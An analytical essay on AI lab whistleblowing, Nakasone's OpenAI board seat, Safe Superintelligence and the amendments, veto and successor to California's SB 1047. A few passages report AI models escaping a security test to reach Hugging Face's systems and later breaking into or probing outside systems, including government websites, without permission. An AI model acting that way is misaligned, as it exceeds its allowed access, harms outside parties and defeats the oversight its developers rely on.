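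4. They will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Employees should start with an adequate anonymous process if there is one. Until there is, they should be free to go to the public.

Mowshowitz found it telling that none of the current OpenAI employees who signed the letter gave their names, though he noted that the signatories were a small share of the company's current and former staff. Carroll Wainwright, who signed a week after leaving OpenAI, had lost faith that its nonprofit board could control the business. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he had nothing to warn about and had signed partly to show that the letter was about every lab.

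Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories offered few details. Kokotajlo made only one specific allegation in the New York Times. He said some employees thought Bing was running a newer GPT-4 that Microsoft had not tested properly before release. Microsoft denied it. Mowshowitz soon reported that Microsoft had confirmed testing an early version of the new Bing in India without a safety board's approval, so Kokotajlo's allegation, though thin, had some basis.

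### The fight over confidential information

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI agreed that whistleblower protections must exist, but called this version "obviously crazy". He thought the fourth principle would let safety staff disclose secrets, including potentially dangerous ones, whenever they judged it right. He also thought it would damage a working arrangement in which lab employees had always been free to talk publicly about AI killing everyone, with their leaders' support, as long as they kept confidential information to themselves. If they reserved a right to break that rule, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings, and they would lose the chance to prevent harm from inside.

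Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had asked for her ethical concerns before launches, knowing she might delay or stop a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. This is good evidence that teams will tolerate someone who objects internally, but not that they would tolerate someone who might later take the objection to a newspaper.

Jacob Hilton, another signatory, was more concerned with the public. The companies' main assurances about safety are voluntary commitments, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for dangerous capabilities, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company is keeping them. An employee who discovers a breach may have nobody to tell except the company that committed it. Hilton credited OpenAI with dropping a rule that could cost people their vested equity if it fired them for breaking confidentiality, but it could still fire them or sue them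 for damages. Saunders explained that the letter's real aim was to get companies to build a reporting procedure that people would use. Mowshowitz added that a company like OpenAI was unlikely to do so unless failing to do it had consequences, and the fourth principle supplied one.

Saunders's reading fits the text better than Achiam's, since the principle applies only when other processes have failed or do not exist. But the letter does not say who decides that a process has failed. In practice the employee would often decide, and Achiam was right to worry about that.

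Mowshowitz backed the first three principles and called them uncontroversial, though he wished everyone luck with the third. He thought the fourth went too far, because no company could credibly promise not to retaliate and the threat of disclosure would do a lot of damage. He did think it reasonable that, at a minimum, people who sound the alarm should not face lawsuits or blacklisting. Beyond that, he relied on a duty to warn, under which someone who is sure the danger is great enough should break the rules and accept the consequences. He admitted that this was not ideal, and wanted a regulator that could hear such concerns in confidence.

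The duty to warn does not help an employee who cannot risk the consequences. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose nearly $2 million and Aschenbrenner gave up almost $1 million. A colleague with debts, children or a visa that depends on the job might know just as much and say nothing. The prospect of a large loss does discourage careless leaks, and accepting it shows that an employee is sincere, but not that the employee is right. The people who can accept such a loss are also not always the ones who saw the problem. Mowshowitz's example was Kokotajlo, who, as he says himself, revealed no confidential information. He was ready to lose the money to stay free to criticise, and the first principle would have given him that freedom without the loss.

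A ban on suing or blacklisting employees who raise concerns would make speaking out less risky, although blacklisting is hard to prove. A regulator would help much more, because an employee could report a danger and keep the job. No such regulator existed in June 2024, so the cautious option was to report concerns internally, and Aschenbrenner says he was punished for doing that.

A reader who practises securities law suggested in a comment on the post that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron accounting scandal, might also protect OpenAI's staff. The act covers people who work for contractors to listed companies, so they might qualify through OpenAI's work for Microsoft if OpenAI was hiding a risk that mattered to Microsoft's shareholders. It protects reports to managers, law enforcement and Congress, but not to the press. This would have been useful to know, though few people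 would want to risk their careers on such an indirect argument.

### Whistleblower law and resignations since then

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill close to what Mowshowitz wanted, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues use a recent case to illustrate the gap the bill would fill. An OpenAI model broke out of a security test and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. If an employee had foreseen this and told the government, it is unclear whether current law would have protected them.

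The bill would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment gave the protections their best chance of a vote, but in August they were still only a proposal. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's had got only as far as committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

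California's AI safety act, SB 53, already protects employees who report safety risks, but only if the risk is catastrophic, which means more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed who is eligible and weakened the safeguards. Even these protections may not last, because a draft that senators were negotiating in September would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

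Legal protection will not settle every case. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said the firing had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. As with Aschenbrenner, outsiders cannot tell whether the company's stated reason is the real one. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation is a warning to everyone still working there.

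People who leave can now speak more freely, and the public sometimes listens. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and posted an accusation that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the post went viral. Within days, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would match that. It is hard to say how much Coxon influenced them, because the labs were also disclosing that their models had broken into outside systems.

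Employees who raised concerns internally had less success. At the end of that month, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. Hilton had described this situation in 2024. On the same day, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies signed an accord with Donald Trump that commits them to independent auditors. Auditors could check whether the companies keep their promises, but the accord is voluntary. In Congress, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

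### Nakasone joins the board

General Paul Nakasone had led the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, and been responsible for the country's cyberdefence. He left government in February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board in June, starting on its Safety and Security Committee. Many people were appalled. Some cited the NSA's record of mass surveillance, and one popular account said the government now had full control of OpenAI.

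Mowshowitz mostly took OpenAI's appointment of a former head of the NSA as good news. He already wanted the labs better protected against spies, and someone with that background would know what those spies can do. He could also imagine worse motives, such as reassuring critics or winning government contracts. If the government had insisted on the appointment, he thought it mattered whether officials wanted to protect OpenAI's secrets or take them. He thought OpenAI was behaving like a villain, so he was not worried about how the appointment looked.

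This was a reasonable view of weak evidence. One director can ask for better security but has to rely on the company to provide it, and Aschenbrenner's complaint had been that OpenAI called security its top priority and then did not pay for it. OpenAI disclosed a different kind of failure in September 2026. Lau and colleagues report that the company's own models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission, including American and Australian government websites. Nakasone's experience with foreign spies is only partly relevant to that problem, and the episode does not show whether he made the company's secrets safer.

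### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It would have a small team and sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that it could ignore commercial pressure. The founders planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure safety stayed ahead. Sutskever said they meant safety in the sense of nuclear safety, rather than the "trust and safety" work of moderating a product's output.

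Mowshowitz believed Sutskever had the best of intentions but condemned his new company. He conceded that having no products was an improvement of sorts, and he liked the comparison with nuclear safety. But he found no meaningful explanation of how the company would make its system safe. Sutskever had said a safe superintelligence should not harm humanity on a large scale and might be built on values like liberty and democracy, which describes the result but not how to achieve it. Yudkowsky asked to see an alignment plan he could not refute in 120 seconds. Another user pointed out that people worried about safety at OpenAI had already left to start rival labs in 2021 and 2023.

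Mowshowitz had good reason to criticize the missing plan, but it is less certain that adding one more competitor does harm. If Anthropic's releases did little to speed up its rivals, as he thought plausible, a small company with no products would presumably speed them up even less, at least until it succeeded. His objection is strongest if the company succeeds, because the first system outsiders see could be the dangerous one.

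By late 2025 Sutskever had moved towards this objection. In the interview Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever said the company had raised $3 billion. When Patel asked whether it still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe." He still liked being insulated from the market, but saw two reasons to change course: superintelligence might take longer than expected, and people needed to see powerful AI because they could not imagine it from essays. Over the previous year he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance. He said even the direct route would have included a gradual release.

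He also described a different kind of superintelligence, more like a brilliant 15-year-old who can learn any job quickly than a finished expert. This makes safety harder in one way, because a system that keeps learning on the job can change after it has passed its tests.

On alignment, Sutskever now proposed building AI that cares about all sentient life. He thought this might be easier than building AI that cares about humans alone, because the AI would be sentient too. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so humans would be a tiny minority of those it cared about. Sutskever accepted that this might not be the best goal. He said capping the power of the strongest systems would help, but he was not sure how to do it.

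## Why did he think the June 2024 amendments weakened California's SB 1047?

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to make companies check whether their most powerful AI models could cause a catastrophe. The main examples were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human.

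The developer of a "covered model" would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, write and follow a safety plan, and hold it back if an unreasonable risk remained. An executive would have certified compliance every year, under penalty of perjury, to a new state agency called the Frontier Model Division. The bill also protected whistleblowers. According to *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, the maximum fine was 10 percent of the cost of developing the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. It also notes that the most advanced models at the time had used only about a tenth of the bill's threshold for computing power, so the duties would have applied to their successors.

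### The $100 million condition

Until June, SB 1047 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any other model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much computing in 2024. The amendments of 5 June dropped the equivalent-capability clause. They also limited the bill to models whose training compute cost more than $100 million at average market prices. Wiener had announced this limit at a public event where, according to Transformer's *Wiener*, he said he wanted a light touch and was "not looking to cover startups".

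Mowshowitz published his reading on 6 June and called this change "The Big Flip". He objected that the old law would have become stricter over time, while the new one would become looser. A model now had to pass both tests, so the real threshold was either 10^26 operations or the amount of computing that $100 million could buy, whichever was higher. He cited a rough estimate by Anthropic's Jack Clark that 10^26 operations cost $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100 chips. Clark expected the next generation of chips to cut the price much further. The effect on the threshold is simple arithmetic:

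| Market price of 10^26 operations | Computing a model needs before the law applies |
|---|---|
| $110 million | 10^26 operations |
| $70 million | about 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $35 million | about 2.9 × 10^26 |
| $17.5 million | about 5.7 × 10^26 |

Once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, the computing threshold doubles whenever the price of computing halves. Better algorithms loosen the law further, because they produce a more capable model with the same computing. Suppose that over one year the price of 10^26 operations falls from $70 million to $35 million and algorithms become three times as efficient, the yearly gain Aschenbrenner assumed. A model trained with about 3.3 × 10^25 operations would then match a 2024 model trained with 10^26, so the old text would cover it. The new text would exempt even a model trained with more than eight times as many operations.

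Despite the title of his post, *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz hoped the change would matter little in practice, because the biggest models would soon cost far more than $100 million and anyone who spent less would be behind the frontier. Those developers could already avoid most of the bill's duties through the limited duty exemption, so the new condition only saved them some paperwork.

This is reassuring only as long as models behind the frontier are harmless. If the leading model of 2026 could help someone build a biological weapon, another company could train an equally capable one for under $100 million a few years later. Under the original bill, that company could not honestly have claimed the exemption, but under the amended bill it would not need to. The Assembly committee noticed part of this problem and wrote that the legislature might have to change the dollar threshold if cheaper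 models proved dangerous.

### Fine-tuning, shutdown and the standard of proof

Mowshowitz welcomed most of the other changes, above all one he called "The Big Fix", which dealt with fine-tuning (giving an existing model additional training). Before June, a company that released a model's weights might have been liable for unrelated models that other people later built on top of it. Under the amendment, anyone who altered a model using more than 25 percent of the original training compute became responsible for the result. The original developer had to give others enough information to calculate that threshold. Mowshowitz had suggested essentially this rule himself.

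The amendments also clarified that developers had to be able to shut down, and report safety incidents for, only the copies they controlled. Developers can't recall open weights after releasing them. Mowshowitz saw this as a special exception for open models that undermined the bill's purpose, since a dangerous model is a more serious problem when nobody can shut it down. He called any remaining complaint on this point "Obvious Nonsense". He had understood the intention correctly, but the California Chamber of Commerce still found the wording unnecessarily hard to interpret, and the committee simplified it within two weeks.

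Another change corrected the test for whether a model had a "hazardous capability". Under the old wording, a model had one if a catastrophe would be significantly harder to cause without access to a covered model. Once covered models became common, an unremarkable one could fail this test simply because it was more useful than having none. Under the new wording, a model counted as hazardous only if it added significant danger beyond what people could do with models that qualified for the limited duty exemption. Mowshowitz credited Charles Foster with spotting this and was pleased with it.

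It lasted less than two weeks. The committee worried that the law might not cover a robot that stabbed people, because its creator could have done the same harm just as easily with a knife. The committee replaced the whole comparison with a narrower exclusion for harm caused by publicly accessible information. In *AI #69*, Mowshowitz thought the new wording on harm was similar enough, though he was not certain. He seems not to have noticed that it removed a change he had praised.

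The last clarification concerned the proof developers needed to claim the exemption. The bill had required them to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model was hazardous. It now required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or practical certainty. Mowshowitz thought the bill had probably meant this all along.

### The limited duty exemption

The exemption let developers skip most of the bill's requirements if they could give reasonable assurance that a covered model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. A developer could do this by pointing out that the model was less capable than others already known to be safe. Mowshowitz thought this kept SB 1047 from hitting "the little guy". The exemption was also optional, so it could only make the law easier to obey.

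The Chamber of Commerce objected that developers had to decide whether a model qualified for the exemption before training it, but could not know what it could do until they had trained and tested it. The Chamber called this a "catch-22" that stopped companies from training frontier models altogether. The committee quoted the argument with approval and removed the exemption later in June. It also argued that because the bill assumed models above a certain size were inherently risky, it made little sense to exempt some of them.

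The Chamber was wrong that the clause prevented training, because a company that could not claim the exemption could still train its model by following the ordinary rules. It was right that a company building something new could not be sure of qualifying, but the clause was meant for companies that were not building anything new. Mowshowitz could hardly believe that a business lobby had fought to remove an option that saved businesses money. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on LessWrong, agrees that removing it made the bill more costly without improving safety.

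By then, however, the exemption no longer benefited "the little guy". After the $100 million condition was added, the only developers who needed the exemption were those spending more than that on a single model while still trailing the leaders. Mowshowitz acknowledged this and thought losing the exemption would do limited harm, since such a company could write a short safety plan explaining that its model was far behind Google's. The same round of changes made outside audits compulsory from 2028. It is therefore fair to say that the amendments of 5 June weakened the bill, but the later ones added duties for the companies that remained covered.

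### The case against the bill

The policy writer Dean Ball opposed SB 1047 from the start. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, published on Marginal Revolution in April 2024, he argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never help a criminal. He asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had risked prison over what people did with their computers. The June definition of reasonable assurance answered part of this objection by not requiring a guarantee, but the penalty for perjury remained.

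Ball's *SB 1047 is Amended*, published in Hyperdimensional in August, listed three objections that he said had hardly changed. The new agency would lack expertise and come under political pressure. The bill required companies to meet safety standards that did not yet exist. Its liability rules would make it difficult, perhaps impossible, to release future frontier models openly.

The June amendments did little about any of these and gave the agency more power by letting it accredit auditors and adjust the compute thresholds from 2027. *AI #69* replies to Ball's concern that officials would abuse such powers. Mowshowitz pointed out that the agency could not change the $100 million figure, so lowering the compute threshold for new models would achieve nothing. He was right, but the threshold for fine-tuned models had no dollar minimum, and he conceded that officials could, in theory, set it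 badly.

Ball also objected more broadly that public policy should respond to known facts, not to guesses about a technology whose future was radically uncertain, whether those guesses came from Sam Altman, Wiener, Mowshowitz or himself. If AI really were becoming that dangerous, he wrote, something like the amended SB 1047 would be among the lightest ways to reduce the risk. His main disagreement with Mowshowitz was therefore over how dangerous AI was about to become, which redrafting the bill could not settle. Mowshowitz had predicted that reactions to the June amendments would show "a lot about who people are". Ball still opposed the bill almost as strongly as before, but the amendments had barely changed the parts he objected to most.

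Open-weights developers had a more practical problem. Howard (2024), in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, had put their complaint to the bill's authors in April, but the best evidence for it appears in the committee's own analysis. Leaked specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI reported that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth of that total. The change is not necessarily dangerous, but it shows how little data a stranger needs to alter a model. Yet under the fixed threshold that replaced the 25 percent rule later in June, the original developer would have been responsible for versions altered with up to nearly a third of the original computing. The committee doubted that anyone could guarantee safety over such a range.

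Mowshowitz drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He argued that if anyone can strip out the safeguards at almost no cost, a developer whose responsibility ends at the first modification is never responsible for anything. Both arguments are sound, and together they imply that the developer of a dangerous enough model might have to keep its weights private. Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* objected that this required open-source developers to do the impossible. Mowshowitz saw it as a reason to worry about releasing such weights at all.

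Other critics wanted the state to regulate uses of AI instead of the models. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* called regulating the models the bill's fundamental mistake. According to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*, the start-up investor Y Combinator argued in a June letter, signed by more than 100 start-ups, that the people who abuse these tools should bear the responsibility. At Wiener's event, Ari Kagan, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, answered this argument by saying that terrorism is already illegal, but that this will not stop a terrorist group with a sufficiently powerful model.

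### Small businesses and academics

Mowshowitz wrote on 6 June that it was now "Obvious Nonsense" to claim that SB 1047 would affect academics or small businesses. He was very nearly right about who had to obey the developer rules, because hardly any university or small company spends $100 million on training one model.

The later June amendments created an exception under which anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations took on a developer's duties, regardless of cost. At Clark's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, that much fine-tuning would cost about $21 million, and less as computing became cheaper. A well-funded start-up might spend that much, although it would be hard to call such a company a small business.

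The better objection was about indirect effects. Researchers and start-ups often build on large models that someone else paid to train and released for free, and Tech Policy Press argued that they would suffer badly if those releases stopped. An *Open Letter* asking for a veto made a similar argument and had 228 signatories, with Berkeley professors Ion Stoica and Joseph Gonzalez listed first. A law can do great harm to people who have no duties under it, so Mowshowitz's claim was wrong as he worded it.

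How much these researchers and start-ups stood to lose depended on whether open models would ever be large enough for the law to apply. Mowshowitz thought it plausible that none would be. He noted a claim that Meta had used only slightly more than 3 × 10^25 operations on its largest Llama 3 model, which would put it well below the threshold. He did not point out that the rising threshold he disliked was their best protection, because each fall in the price of computing would have let Meta release a bigger model without coming under the law.

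### The veto and SB 53

Wiener amended the bill again in August, partly in response to Anthropic. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, lists the changes on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors:

- The Frontier Model Division disappeared, and an existing agency took over its main powers under a nine-member board.
- "Reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, replaced "reasonable assurance".
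- The perjury penalty went, and the state could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk.
- Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model had no obligations as its developer.
- Developers had to specify their tests before releasing a model, and no longer before training it.

The last change dealt with the sensible part of the Chamber's complaint, and the $10 million minimum closed the gap Mowshowitz had conceded in June. Ball thought the Division had in effect survived and that companies still could not tell what reasonable care would require. Mowshowitz accepted in his *Guide to SB 1047* that some of the compromises had weakened the bill, but he called it "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get".

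The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued in his veto letter that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so.

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) connects Newsom's objection to the clause on equivalent capability, which legislators had removed under political pressure. With that clause, the bill would have covered a smaller model that performed as well as a very large one. It might still have missed a narrow model that was good at designing viruses and little else, so restoring the clause would have answered only part of the objection.

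Astral Codex Ten, which told the story from the supporters' side using anonymous sources, did not believe Newsom's stated reason for the veto. Opponents had spent months demanding that the bill leave small models alone, and Newsom had no stricter bill to offer. The post blamed wealthy donors close to the governor. It shows that they had influence, but not that they caused the veto.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts whose report became the basis for Senator Scott Wiener's next bill, SB 53, according to Wiener's office. SB 53 became law in 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it as "much narrower" than SB 1047 and said it relied on transparency. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each model they release. The June 2024 text of SB 1047 would also have required developers to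 hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk. According to the same committee, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, while a July 2025 draft of SB 53 required them only to disclose whether they could. This approach is close to Ball's suggestion after the veto that SB 1047 be split into smaller pieces, one of which was transparency.

SB 53 also has a different test for who must comply. Its full duties apply to developers that pass a compute threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company of that size isn't exempted when computing gets cheaper, which avoids the flaw Mowshowitz found in SB 1047's $100 million condition. But a company with less revenue has lighter duties, however capable its model is. For example, Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence could build a superintelligence without ever facing the full duties if it kept to its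 plan of having no products.
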